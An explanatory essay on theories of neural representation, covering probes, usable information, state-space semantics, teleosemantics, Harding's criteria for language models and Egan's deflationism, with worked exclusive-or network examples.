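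Onoo and colleagues used a readout called feature inversion, which searches for an input whose activations match the given ones as closely as possible. They added random noise to the activations produced by 64 photographs, then tried to recover each photograph from the noisy activations. In the lower and middle layers of VGG19, an image-recognition network, the recovered images had correlations of at least 0.9 with the photographs, even when the noisy activations had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the original activations. The same was true in the lower and middle layers of a second vision model, but only in the lower layers of a third.

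They conclude that a single image corresponds to a broad region of activation space, not one point. That seems right for this readout. They connect it to redundancy, since noise does less harm when many units carry overlapping information. But feature inversion repeatedly runs the network while adjusting a trial image. No later layer does this, so the experiment shows what an outside observer with a copy of the network could recover.

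### What a hidden layer gains

If information can only shrink from layer to layer, it is hard to see what the layers are for. The exclusive-or network shows what the count of bits leaves out. Suppose that a linear decoder could read the answer from the input, so that for some weights w₁ and w₂ and some constant b, the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive exactly when the answer is 1. For the inputs (1,0) and (0,1) this requires:

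w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0

For (0,0) and (1,1) it requires:

b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the first pair gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and adding the second pair gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These can't both be true, so no such weights exist. The weights 1 and −2 on the hidden units, however, give the answer exactly. The hidden layer has lost half a bit of information about the input, but a much simpler decoder can now compute the answer.

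The second hidden unit is an even clearer case. Its activation is h₂ = ReLU(h₁ − 1), so it adds 0 bits of information once h₁ is known. The linear decoder still needs h₂, because h₁ alone takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 where the answers are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and no single cut-off on h₁ separates answers of 1 from answers of 0.

According to the usable-format view, a layer represents what a simple decoder could extract from it. Alain and Bengio illustrate the case for this view by comparing a picture of a lion with a hex dump, a printout of an image file's data as rows of digits and letters. The hex dump contains more information, but only the picture would help someone who had to run from the lion. In their view, neural networks are about "distilling computationally-useful representations", which information theory doesn't measure.

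Their linear probe does measure it. For each layer, they trained a separate linear classifier to predict the correct label from the layer's activation vector h:

prediction = softmax(Wh + b)

Probes have been compared to thermometers placed at different points. A probe uses softmax to turn a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts only the probe's weights, W and b, and leaves the network unchanged. A linear probe also has a practical advantage over a more complex one because its training can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally the best.

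Alain and Bengio applied probes to ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs and whose layers are grouped into 16 blocks. A probe chose the wrong category for 94% of the test images after the first block and 31% after the last. The error rose only once from one block to the next, from 76% to 77%. They found this regularity surprising, because training directly pushes only the last layer to be linearly readable.

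Part of the improvement comes from giving the probes more inputs at deeper blocks. To keep the probes small, each channel (a map of one unit's responses across the image) was reduced to a single number. Deeper blocks have more channels, so the probe received 256 numbers after the first block and 2,048 after the last. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% over six blocks that all have 1,024 channels, so the extra inputs can't account for all of the improvement.

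A layer can also make a property easier to read out without having learned anything about it. In a small untrained network for recognizing handwritten digits, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers, and the largest drop came at the first ReLU. This is one reason why probes need controls.

### Information for a particular decoder

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the usable-format view its own measure in bits. It starts from a puzzle about encrypted messages. According to information theory, an opponent's encrypted messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, though they are useless to anyone who can't break the code. The measure therefore depends on a family V of permitted decoders:

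I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average surprise that any decoder in V can achieve when predicting Y from X. Surprise is measured in bits. A decoder that gave the true value a probability of 1/2 has 1 bit of surprise, and one that gave it 1/4 has 2. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for decoders that predict Y without seeing X. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information, so the information view is the special case of an unlimited decoder.

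When the decoder is limited, processing can add usable information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives the example of decrypting a message. A hidden layer can have the same effect. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a layer may hold a lot of information about a property, but in such a nonlinear form that little of it is usable. Unlike mutual information, usable information also depends on whether the decoder predicts the label from the activations or the activations from the label.

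The following values are for the exclusive-or network, with decoders that take a weighted sum and turn it into a probability with a sigmoid.

| What the decoder receives | Information about the answer (bits) | Usable by a linear decoder (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 0 |
| h₁ | 1 | 0 |
| h₂ | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| h₁ and h₂ | 1 | 1 |

The value in the middle column can't rise between the full input and the full hidden layer, and it stays at 1. The value in the right-hand column rises from 0 to 1.

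Usable information can also be measured for a single input, and it is negative when the decoder would have predicted better without the activation. For example, the best decoder that receives only h₂ gives the answer 1 a probability of 2/3 when h₂ is 0, because the answer is 1 in two of the three such cases. For the input (0,0), the answer is 0, to which this decoder gives a probability of only 1/3. Without h₂, it would have given 1/2. The usable information for this input is therefore −0.58 bits, although h₂ helps on average.

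A negative value is close to the everyday idea of a misleading signal, so the usable-format view can partly account for error. Baker and colleagues describe two ways it can do this. People sometimes see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose an outlet produces the same activity as a face in the fusiform face area, a part of the brain that responds to faces. At Level 1, the activity represents "a face or an outlet". But if the area's task is to help identify other people, the response to the outlet is a mistake. Alternatively, faces and outlets might produce different activity that no linear decoder can separate perfectly. The cases that the best linear decoder gets wrong are then misrepresentations for a system that reads linearly.

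Specifying a task also reduces the ambiguity over what a state represents, since most of the things a state correlates with don't matter to the task. Some ambiguity remains, because the task itself can be described in different ways. The texture of the maze's walls is irrelevant if the rat's task is to get through the maze, but it could matter a lot if the task is to find food, because the rat might be able to climb a rough wall.

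### Why "linear" is an assumption

A format is usable only relative to a particular decoder. A person's brain uses elaborate processing to identify objects from retinal signals. If this processing counts as the decoder, the retina represents object identity for that person, but not for an outsider with simpler tools. Baker and colleagues compare the retina to an encrypted file, which represents its original contents only for people who have the key.

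Researchers usually justify linear decoders by arguing that they approximate what the next stage of processing could pick up. This argument works fairly well for these artificial networks, because every unit begins by taking a weighted sum of the activations it receives. The output of the exclusive-or network is only a weighted sum. In brains, a linear decoder may be too weak, because single neurons can do more than add up their inputs. It may also be too strong if it draws on all the cells, because each neuron connects to only a small share of them.

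Even in artificial networks, a linear probe underestimates what the rest of the network can extract. In ResNet-50, the probe misclassified about 82% of the images after the fifth block, but only about 31% after the sixteenth. The later blocks worked only from the fifth block's output, so the information was already there, in a form that eleven more blocks could use but one weighted sum could not. Alain and Bengio write that inserting a probe amounts to asking whether there is "any information" about some factor in that part of the model. A successful probe shows that there is, but a failed one may only mean that the information is in another format.

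Successfully decoding a property also doesn't mean that the network needs it. Baker and colleagues cite image networks trained only to categorize objects, regardless of pose. A linear decoder could recover an object's pose from the middle layers of these networks, but not from the input or output layer.

The usable-format view is most vulnerable to objections about the choice of decoder. If any decoder is allowed, the view becomes the same as the information view. Researchers can limit the decoder for convenience, but then what counts as a representation depends as much on their tools as on the network. The natural remedy is to choose the decoder that the network itself contains, but this brings the view close to requiring that the network actually use the information.

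### Position in activation space

A linear decoder's success depends on where the activation vectors lie. The exclusive-or network, for example, helps a linear decoder by moving (0,1) and (1,0) to the same point. Some researchers have gone further and treated the arrangement of the points as the representation itself.

Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, trained a network to predict the next word of a sentence. The network had 70 hidden units. After each word, it copied their activations and fed them back in with the next word. The vocabulary was 8 nouns, 12 verbs, "who" and a full stop. Each item had its own input unit, so nothing in the input marked a word as a noun or as a plural. The sentences included relative clauses, which can put many words between a subject and its verb. The network could not learn the task when Elman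 started with the full range of sentences, but it succeeded when he began with simple sentences and added complex ones in stages.

Elman then recorded the hidden activations after every word and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. He compared, for example, "boy who boys chase chases boy" with "boys who boys chase chase boy", neither of which the network had seen in training. Along the second component, the paths of the two sentences separated at the first word and stayed apart throughout the relative clause, which is identical in both. They came together at the main verb, after which the prediction no longer depends on whether the subject was singular or plural.

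Other components separated nouns from verbs, subjects from objects, and verbs that need an object from verbs that don't. A relative clause traced roughly the same path as a main clause, but shifted slightly in the space, and a clause nested inside it was shifted further in the same way. The pattern became unreliable after about three levels of nesting.

With 70 components to choose from, a researcher can probably find one that separates almost any two sentences. The result on singular and plural is more convincing because the difference lasts for about as long as the task requires it. The network also kept some distinctions that the task didn't require. For example, successive relative clauses followed different paths, though the network could have processed them as repeats of the same pattern. Elman expected no single hidden unit to match any of these grammatical properties, since they vary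 along directions that involve multiple units.

The philosopher Paul Churchland built a theory of meaning, state-space semantics, on this picture. In this theory, an activation vector's meaning depends on its position in activation space, and nearby vectors have similar meanings. Churchland's example was a space for faces, with axes for properties such as nose width, in which similar-looking faces are close together. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, list several points in favour of the idea, including that it would explain why different people largely agree about which things are similar and why they identify a word faster after seeing a related one.

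Fodor and Lepore (1999) argue in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, as they had since 1992, that a position means something only relative to a set of axes. If the axis for nose width stood instead for the weight of the face's owner, neighbouring points would no longer represent faces that look alike. To say that two people have similar concepts, we therefore have to know that the axes of their spaces have the same meanings. Churchland had hoped that similarity of position could replace sameness of meaning, but his theory has to assume sameness of meaning before it can compare positions. The difficulty seems even worse for neural networks, because two networks may have different numbers of units, and nothing guarantees that the first unit in one is related to the first unit in the other.

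### Comparing distances

Laakso and Cottrell answered that nobody has to match the axes. They proposed to compare only the distances between points:

1. Give both networks the same set of inputs and record the hidden activation vectors.
2. In each network, calculate the distance between the vectors for every pair of inputs.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances.

The method works for any number of units, and rotating, shifting or uniformly stretching either space doesn't change the result. For example, the two exclusive-or networks have different numbers of hidden units, but each gives six distances between its four inputs. The correlation between the two lists of distances is 0.76.

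For their experiments, Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The data were measurements of the light in each sample at different wavelengths. They presented these measurements in four formats, which they compared to the sense organs of different species:

- **Real:** 12 measurements, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- **Binary:** the same measurements written as 0s and 1s, which gave 96 inputs.
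- **Gaussian:** each measurement as a bump of activity spread over five units.
- **Sequential:** only the sample's number in the list, from 001 to 627, as three digits.

The sequential format contains no measurements at all. It can work because the list was in order of colour, with all the reds first.

In the first experiment, Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks with three hidden units on each format. Correlations were above 0.87 between networks trained on the same format from different random starting weights. They were above 0.8 between networks trained on the real, binary and Gaussian formats, and somewhat lower between these networks and the sequential ones.

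In the second experiment, they varied the number of hidden units from 1 to 10, using the sequential format and a real format with all 61 original measurements. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. The results for the other networks were as follows.

| Average correlation of distances | Real format | Sequential format |
|---|---|---|
| Between hidden layers of different sizes | 0.934 | 0.934 |
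| Between the hidden layer and the input | 0.232 | 0.333 |

The hidden layers were therefore very similar to each other but not to their inputs. This is good evidence that networks of different sizes can arrive at nearly the same arrangement of points, and it answers the claim that nobody could compare them.

The evidence about different "species" is weaker. The real and Gaussian inputs were themselves almost perfectly correlated, and the binary inputs had a correlation of about 0.6 with both, so the similarity of those hidden layers comes partly from the inputs. Only the sequential format really differs, and in the second experiment the correlation between hidden layers trained on it and on the real format was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought the likely reason was shorter training. They published a longer account of the work in 2000.

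Churchland called the method a decisive answer to the objection. Fodor and Lepore replied that it answers a different question. The axes of a hidden layer are units, and a position records how active each unit is, whereas the axes in Churchland's theory of meaning are properties such as the width of a nose. In their view, showing that two networks with different numbers of units are in similar states is like explaining how a tube and a transistor can both be amplifiers, and has nothing in particular to do with meaning.

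They also argued that concepts can differ even if one person's space is contained in another's. Suppose two people both place rocks at the hard end of one axis and the heavy end of another. The second person also has an axis for how animate things are, and thinks rocks are more animate than turtles. The two agree on every axis they share, but it would be odd to say they have the same concept of a rock.

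The experiments show that researchers can compare networks without knowing what any axis means. But to make the comparison, Laakso and Cottrell had to know which colour sample produced each point, and these labels provide the link to colour. The distances show how the network arranges the samples, and a network that sorted something else entirely could in principle have the same distances. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that the same information can be read out of two layers. In the pair of exclusive-or networks with a correlation of 0.76, a linear decoder can get the answer from one hidden layer but not from the other.

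Churchland accepted that the axes themselves must get their meaning from causal links between the network and the world. Fodor and Lepore asked why such links shouldn't also settle the meaning of everything else. If the redness axis means red because red things affect it, the concept of a dog could mean dog because dogs affect it, and its position in the space would no longer be needed to explain its meaning. They suspected that Churchland was assuming, without saying so, that all the axes stand for sensory properties, and they considered this theory of concepts hopeless. *Empiricism and State Space Semantics* (2005), a chapter in a book about Churchland, defends the theory as more workable than they thought. It concludes that Churchland had answered only some of their objections.

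In *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, Shea (2003) developed the geometric idea differently, attributing content to clusters of points that form during training rather than to positions as such. This helps explain how a network can acquire a new representation. What a cluster represents depends on the inputs that fall into it, the outputs the network produces, and how the cluster developed. A recording of inputs and hidden activations doesn't include the outputs or the cluster's development.

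## The view that a representation must be used by the network

A very small network shows why some researchers want more from a representation than readable information. Each of its two hidden units copies one of the two inputs, which are 0 or 1, and the output depends only on the first unit:

h₁ = x₁

h₂ = x₂

output = h₁ + 0 × h₂

A linear probe can recover x₂ perfectly from the hidden layer by reading h₂, which carries a full bit of information about x₂. But setting h₂ to 0 or any other value changes none of the four outputs. On the use view, the network doesn't represent x₂, because nothing in it uses that information.

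The same problem arises when x₂ is relevant to the task, which matters because a supporter of the usable-format view might answer that x₂ is irrelevant to this network's task. Suppose the network should output 1 whenever at least one input is 1. A linear decoder could get all four answers right from the hidden layer, where x₂ is easy to read, but the network still outputs 0 for (0,1). To explain that mistake, we have to point out that x₂ never affects the output, and adding that the network represents x₂ would only make the mistake harder to understand.

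The main argument for the use view is that researchers usually mention representations to explain what a system does. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, ties the concept to claims of the form "if the system hadn't represented this property, it would have failed the task". Any such claim about x₂ is false. Neuroscientists often reason this way too. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone judging the overall direction of a field of moving dots. Many parts of the nervous system may carry information about the motion of single dots or clusters, but only some influence the judgment. Part of the reason researchers say the brain area MT represents motion is that changing its activity changes a monkey's decisions in such tasks.

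### Ramsey's job-description challenge

In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) recalls being a graduate student in San Diego in the mid-1980s, when researchers there were developing neural network models of the mind. He kept asking how the units in these models were supposed to function as representations, and the answer was often a shrug and "what else could they be doing?"

Ramsey turned the question into the job-description challenge, which requires anyone who calls a state a representation to explain how it does a representation's job in the system. This is different from explaining what the state is about. Someone might hold that a unit in NETtalk is about vowels because vowels activate it, and still not explain what being about vowels contributes to pronouncing a word.

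In Ramsey's view, traditional computer models of thought meet the challenge. Such a system solves a problem by building a model of some part of the world, and its symbols stand for the things in that model. Hidden units are usually called representations on weaker grounds, because they respond reliably to certain stimuli and then affect other units. Ramsey calls this the receptor notion. He argues that such units are better described as relay circuits or causal mediators, and that we could stop talking about what they represent without explaining any less.

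Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, illustrates the charge by contrasting real representations with the firing pin of a rifle. The pin moves when someone pulls the trigger, and its movement sets off the shot. Adding that the pin represents the trigger doesn't explain the shot any better. The first hidden unit of the small network looks much like the pin, since it copies x₁ and passes it on. The charge is therefore also a problem for the simplest version of the use view, because the unit carries information that the network uses, yet it may be only a relay.

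Ramsey concludes that many neural network models explain behaviour without representations, and so are closer to behaviourism than their supporters think. He doesn't conclude that the models are wrong. The philosopher William Bechtel objected that the argument, if it worked, would count against a much wider range of theories, but Ramsey took this as a sign that the problem was widespread. *Representation Re-construed* defends the receptor notion by limiting it to systems that people think of as organisms. This defence might support the claim that frogs have representations, but it does little to support the same claim about a language model.

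### Content from function

Another reply is that a state gets its content from the task it serves. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004) describes Ruth Millikan's version, in which every representation has a producer that makes it and a consumer that responds to it. Natural selection or learning has shaped the two to work together. The representation's content is whatever had to be true on past occasions for the response to help the consumer survive or spread.

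David Papineau applies this to monkeys' alarm calls in *Teleosemantics*. Monkeys run into trees at one call, look up at another and look down at a third. The calls mean leopard, eagle and snake because those are the dangers for which the responses are appropriate. A signal doesn't have to correlate strongly with danger. Beavers splash their tails to warn others, which then dive for cover. A splash can mean danger even if many splashes are false alarms, as long as diving was useful often enough.

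In a hidden layer, the earlier layers would be the producer and the later layers the consumer. Shea's theory also relies on function, and it spells out what counts as the system's task. A task function is an outcome that meets two conditions:

- **The outcome is robust.** The system reaches it from a range of inputs and in a range of external conditions.
- **The outcome has the right history.** Either past instances of it help to explain why the system still produces it, through natural selection, learning from feedback or the organism's own survival, or someone designed the system to produce it.

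Shea's example is a simple machine that moves along a line towards a charging point. One internal register, r, tracks the machine's position, and another, t, holds the position of the charger. The machine calculates the difference between them and drives its wheels accordingly:

δ = t − r

Suppose the charger is at 10 and the machine is at 4. Then δ is 6 and the machine moves forward until δ reaches 0. If a fault adds 2 to r, the machine stops at 8 and its battery runs down. On Shea's account, r correctly represents the machine's position in the first case and misrepresents it in the second, which explains why the machine reaches the charger only in the first.

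This partly answers Ramsey. The machine reaches the same place from many starting points, even if someone pushes it off course. An account that listed only the immediate causes and effects of each register would miss what these journeys have in common. The firing pin has no comparable pattern, since every step matches the one before. Shea admits that the machine isn't very robust, so talk of representation adds only a little to the explanation. The same is probably true of many small networks.

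### How training could supply a function

In another version, the charging machine learns its task. The value of t changes at random from time to time, sending the machine to different places, until it happens to reach the charger. Recharging then fixes t at its current value. From then on, the machine goes to the charger because going there led to recharging in the past.

Gradient descent can do something similar to the small network. Suppose that the task is to output x₁, that the hidden units already copy the inputs, and that the output weights w₁ and w₂ both start at 0.5. Training changes each weight by:

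Δw = −η × average of [(output − target) × h]

Here h is the activation that the weight multiplies, η is the step size, and the average is over the four inputs. With η = 1, the first step moves w₁ to 0.625 and w₂ to 0.375. Further steps bring w₁ to 1 and w₂ to 0.

The first unit now affects the output because its effect reduced the error during training, which is the kind of history Millikan and Shea require. The second unit has no such history, since training removed its influence. It still copies x₂, however. Once w₂ is 0, changes in h₂ no longer affect the error, so plain gradient descent leaves the weights into the unit unchanged.

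Gradient descent mostly reinforces small improvements rather than complete successes. This is compatible with Shea's view, because he also counts learning from outcomes that only come close to the target.

Deciding which tasks a language model has learned is harder. As Harding notes, developers train these models in stages with different objectives, and people then use them for tasks that nobody trained them to do. It is unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt counts as the right sort of history. Selection also acts on whole models, because people soon stop using unsuccessful ones.

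If representation depends on history, two networks with identical weights might represent different things because one was trained and the other arose by chance, even though their activations would be identical for every input. Shea gives a similar example, in which an earthquake throws together a copy of the charging machine in an engineer's workshop. At first the copy has no task, so it isn't a failure if a random event sends it somewhere else. It begins to acquire a task only after it has recharged a few times. Shea accepts this odd result and argues that the history required can be very short. The problem rarely arises in practice for trained networks, but it means that a recording of activations alone can't settle what a network represents.

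### Harding's criteria for language models

Harding set out to make ideas like these testable in language models. The researcher first chooses a task, a measure of how good each output is, and a layer that divides the model into upstream and downstream parts. The layer's activations then represent a property, such as whether a noun is singular, if they meet three criteria: they carry information about the property, the model uses that information for the task, and they can misrepresent the property.

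To test for **information**, the researcher trains a probe and measures its error on inputs it was not trained on. A low enough error guarantees that the mutual information between the activations and the property is above some threshold.

For **use**, the researcher changes the activations so that the property becomes harder to read, and checks whether the output gets worse. Harding calls this an "ablate" intervention, but it is more selective than setting a unit to zero. If g is a probe for the property and a is the intervention, the probe's uncertainty has to rise:

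H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

This should hold for every successful probe that might plausibly read the property the way the downstream layers do, because nobody knows exactly how they read it. The predictions of probes for all other properties should stay about the same. Otherwise, an attempt to remove information about whether a noun is singular might also damage information about the sentence's grammatical structure, and a worse output would be weak evidence that the network uses number.

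The output also has to get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. If removing the information about grammatical number changes this to 50% each, the model was probably using that information. If the model instead switches to "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the output may be worse for the task, but the model still distinguishes singular from plural.

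To test for **misrepresentation**, the researcher looks at inputs the model gets wrong. Harding's example is a model that classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activations so that the probes' predictions move towards "noun", again leaving other properties alone. If the model then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the activations had misrepresented the word.

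The small network, with the task of reporting x₁, shows how the criteria separate its two hidden units.

| Criterion | Test | Result for x₁ and h₁ | Result for x₂ and h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Train a probe for the input | The probe is always right | The probe is always right |
| Use | Set the unit to 0.5, so the probe can't tell 0 from 1 | All four outputs become 0.5 | No output changes |
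| Misrepresentation | Introduce a wrong value, then correct it | The output goes wrong, then recovers | No output changes |

Researchers can only approximate these tests in real models, because they can't train every plausible probe or check every other property. Harding therefore suggests training several probes and comparing the intervention's effect with that of random changes of the same size. The resulting evidence for a representation is a matter of degree. The first unit meets all three criteria even though it is hardly more than a relay, so the tests don't answer Ramsey's objection. Harding regards the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a definition.

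*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying the criteria to a task makes findings less general. If a model used the same activations to judge grammar and to translate, for instance, a researcher would need to establish the representation twice. The paper also rejects the third criterion, because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. That reason seems right about individual cases, since a model can reach a correct answer through two errors that cancel out. But the test on "waltzes" is still useful for finding the source of a particular mistake.

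### Error as an effect suited to another situation

The information view does not allow for mistaken representations because of how the philosopher Fred Dretske defines information. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out, a state can carry the information that something is so, in his sense, only if it is so.

Dretske's solution was that a representation has the *function* of carrying information. A thing can have a function that it fails to perform, as a damaged heart does when it can't pump blood properly. A brain state can therefore have the function of indicating cats even when a small fox sets it off.

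Baker and colleagues describe the same idea in terms of effects. When a hand closes on empty air, some internal state has probably had the effect it would have if an object were there. Similarly, the patched activation of h₁ in the exclusive-or network produced an output of 1, which would have been correct if exactly one input had been 1.

The use view also allows for failures in which the state is correct but the system misuses it. With the prism glasses, the mistake lies in how the visual information guides the hand. Similarly, a network's hidden layer could carry the right value while a later layer has the wrong weights. A researcher who looked only at the final output couldn't tell whether the hidden layer's value was wrong or a later layer had misused it.

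Whether something is an error still depends on the task. A forum post, *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, argues that a language model, judged by its own standard, may simply be predicting the next tokens well. For example, a model might repeat a popular misconception because its training text often did. The activations behind that answer worked as they should if the model's task is to predict text, but they led to a mistake if later training rewarded true answers.

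### Frog food or small moving things

An intervention can show that a state affects behaviour without showing what the state represents. Frogs strike at small, dark, moving things. Baker and colleagues note that researchers have known for decades which part of the brain responds to such things and controls the strike. There is still dispute over whether the activity there represents "frog food" or "small moving object". Stimulating or damaging the cells produces the same behaviour whichever description is correct.

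Appealing to function is of limited help, because theories disagree about how function determines content. On Millikan's account, the state that makes a frog strike represents food, since striking helped the frog's ancestors only when they caught food. On Karen Neander's account, it represents something small, dark and moving, because the frog's visual system can't detect nutritional value and so evolution can't have selected it for detecting that. Millikan would therefore say that a frog striking at a small, dark, moving piece of cardboard has misrepresented it. Neander would disagree, but she would count it as an error when a frog with brain damage tries to catch its own limbs.

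The philosopher Paul Pietroski challenges Millikan's account further with an imaginary case. Creatures called kimu evolve a brain state that red things trigger. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise, and thereby escape predators called snorf that hunt in the valley. The climb helped them only because it took them away from snorf, so on Millikan's theory the state represents an absence of snorf. But the kimu may never have seen a snorf, and would happily join a crowd of them gathered around a red flag. Millikan accepts that the state represents an absence of snorf, and replies that a state need not represent what causes it.

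The same choice arises for a hidden unit that activates on French text and makes French words more likely. A researcher could say that the unit represents the text as being in French, because making French words more likely reduced the training error when the text was French. Or it might represent only the few common words that activate it. Testing the unit on an English text that quotes those words would show what it responds to, but researchers could agree on the result and still disagree about whether the unit had misrepresented the text as French.

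### Information that nothing uses yet

Some states matter for learning before they affect behaviour. Baker and colleagues imagine someone who has memorized the sounds of a phrase in a foreign language without knowing what it means. At first the memory doesn't help this person understand the language, but it becomes useful as they learn it. On the use view, the memory doesn't represent the phrase's meaning until then.

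The second hidden unit raises the same difficulty. If the task changed to adding the two inputs, training would only need to move w₂ from 0 to 1. On this view, the hidden layer would then represent x₂, even though its own weights and activations were unchanged. The usable-format view is a better guide to what a model could quickly learn to do, because developers who adapt a model to a new task depend on information being available in a usable format, whether or not the original model used it.

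### Who is the user?

The use view also has to specify what must use a state for it to count as a representation. The most obvious candidate is a later layer, though a state can be used by the next layer without being used by the network as a whole. This would happen if the state changed the next layer but later layers cancelled its effect on the final output. Working memory in the brain is similar, because cells can hold information that the memory system maintains but that never leads to any action.

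A third candidate for the user is an outside observer. In the small network, no later unit uses h₂, but a researcher with a probe does. If the researcher counts as the user, the hidden layer represents x₂, and the use view is no stricter than the usable-format view. But Baker and colleagues point out that scientists usually try to describe what a state does for the system itself.

Sometimes, however, a new user does seem to change a representation's content. A security system could use someone's brain waves to identify them, regardless of what they were thinking. To a baby, its distress may represent only its own condition, but within the pair of baby and parent, the distress represents a need for help.

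Baker and colleagues define the user of a state as whatever process receives the state and performs the task in question. This avoids having to imagine a little reader inside the network. But researchers can describe a network as performing many tasks, at the level of one layer or the whole system, so the same activation can have several users and represent something different for each.

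## The view that representation is a way of describing a network

Some philosophers, called deflationists, think that calling an activation a representation is a way of describing a network that suits the describer's purposes. Suppose researchers have measured everything there is to measure about a hidden unit that activates on French text, including which texts raise its activation, what every later layer does with that activation, and how training set the weights. Deflationists doubt that there is a further fact about whether the unit really represents French.

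Their case starts from disputes that no measurement seems able to settle, such as whether a state in a frog's brain represents flies, food or small dark moving things. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan argues that the answer depends on what we want to explain. "Fly" suits an account of the frog's place in its environment, and "small dark moving thing" suits an account of how its visual system works. Content also has no causal effect of its own. The later layers of a network respond to the number they receive, and would respond the same way whatever that number stood for.

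### The function and the gloss

Egan distinguishes a representation's vehicle, which is a physical state with causes and effects, from its content, which is what the state is about. She is a realist about vehicles but not about content.

Egan distinguishes mathematical content from cognitive content, which is everyday content such as "fly" or "edge." An adding machine illustrates mathematical content. One mapping groups the machine's physical states into symbols, and another assigns each symbol a number, which is its mathematical content. The machine adds if the states that map to 2 and 3 cause it to enter a state that maps to 5, and likewise for other numbers.

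Only the mathematics belongs to what Egan calls the theory proper. In a well-known theory of vision, for example, an early stage computes how quickly light intensity changes from point to point in an image. The theory proper includes this function, the steps that compute it, and the fact that the results normally correlate with the edges of objects. According to Egan's *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, this is enough to explain how the system succeeds. The statement that a state represents an edge is a gloss, or informal characterization. It connects the mathematics to the ability researchers wanted to explain and lets them classify the system's results as accurate or mistaken.

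Orlandi's review, *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* (2026), explains that the book compares this to measurement. We use numbers to describe temperature, but an object at 20°C has no special relationship with the number 20, since the same temperature is 68°F. The temperature is real, though, and it limits which numbers we can use.

Hidden units can count as representations on this account. Egan writes that a neural network model posits representations if it treats patterns of hidden activation as causes of some ability and assigns them contents in a suitable gloss. This won't satisfy Ramsey, who wanted to know what makes a representation more than a causal relay. Egan rejects that demand, arguing that any successful explanation of representation in simpler terms will end with parts that look like relays, just as biochemistry explains life without mentioning a vital force.

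### Three descriptions of the exclusive-or network

A complete mechanical account of the exclusive-or network with two hidden units fits on one line:

output = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

This gives the output for any pair of numbers, including pairs outside the task. For example, the output for (2,1) is −1. It also predicts the result of every intervention, such as the output of 2 for (1,1) when the second hidden unit is set to 0.

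But we can call that 2 a mistake only if we add to the arithmetic that the network's task is exclusive-or. The arithmetic also doesn't show what this network has in common with the one that solves the task with a single hidden unit, because their weights and activations differ. The description "It computes exclusive-or" applies to both networks, and on Egan's account it belongs to the theory proper.

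A gloss relates the function to something outside the network. Suppose the inputs are two switches on a staircase, and the lamp should be on when exactly one of them is up. We could then say the second hidden unit represents both switches being up. If the inputs were instead the votes of two judges, and the output called in a third judge whenever they disagreed, the same activation would represent two votes in favour, even though all the numbers inside the network would be the same.

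Even the function we say a network computes depends partly on how we read its numbers. If 1 means "true", the network computes exclusive-or, but if 0 means "true", it computes a different logical function, whose output is true exactly when the inputs match. Artificial networks leave less room for this kind of choice than brains do, because their activations are already numbers, whereas a neuroscientist has to decide how to turn electrical pulses into numbers.

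### What representation talk adds to an explanation

In *What is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond asks what scientists gain from the concept of representation, and sets aside what a representation is. He argues that the concept lets them use the structure of one thing as a model of another. For example, the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating astronomical relationships, contains a pin that moves in a slot. Researchers describe the pin's motion in terms of an irregularity in the Moon's motion. They can use this description to predict how the pin should move, whether or not it represents the Moon in any deeper sense.

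Richmond thinks neuroscientists do something similar when they use the structure of the environment to model the brain. Elman's work on word prediction fits this account well. Elman described hidden states as encoding a singular or plural subject, which let him use English grammar as a model of the network. From the grammar, one would expect the two kinds of state to stay distinct until the main verb, and they did.

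The idea of misrepresentation is useful when such a model fails. Some failures are only noise, which researchers can leave out to keep the model simple. Others, such as seeing faces in electrical outlets, are systematic enough to reveal how the system works.

In the podcast discussion *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?* (Middlebrooks, 2025), Egan credits the philosopher Rosa Cao with the point that content picks out the important part of a complicated causal story. A frog's strike depends on the fly, the light it reflects, the pattern on the retina and many events in the brain. Describing the brain activity as representing a fly singles out the fly as the part that matters for explaining how the frog catches prey.

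In *What are representations for?*, Cao (2022) lists at least four notions of representation, from conscious thoughts to neural activity that varies with something of interest. In the podcast, Cao defends this variety but warns against confusing one notion with another. For example, a philosopher might read that neuroscientists have found representations in the brain and conclude that the neuroscientists have explained thoughts.

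Critics argue that deflationism is unstable. If being a representation is trivial, deflationists seem to agree with those who deny that representations exist. If it is substantial, a realist could include the deflationists' conditions in a definition. Richmond avoids this problem by offering no definition, a position he calls methodological nominalism. For example, an ecologist can explain a change in fish populations by a loss of trees, even though biologists have no strict definition of "fish" or "tree".

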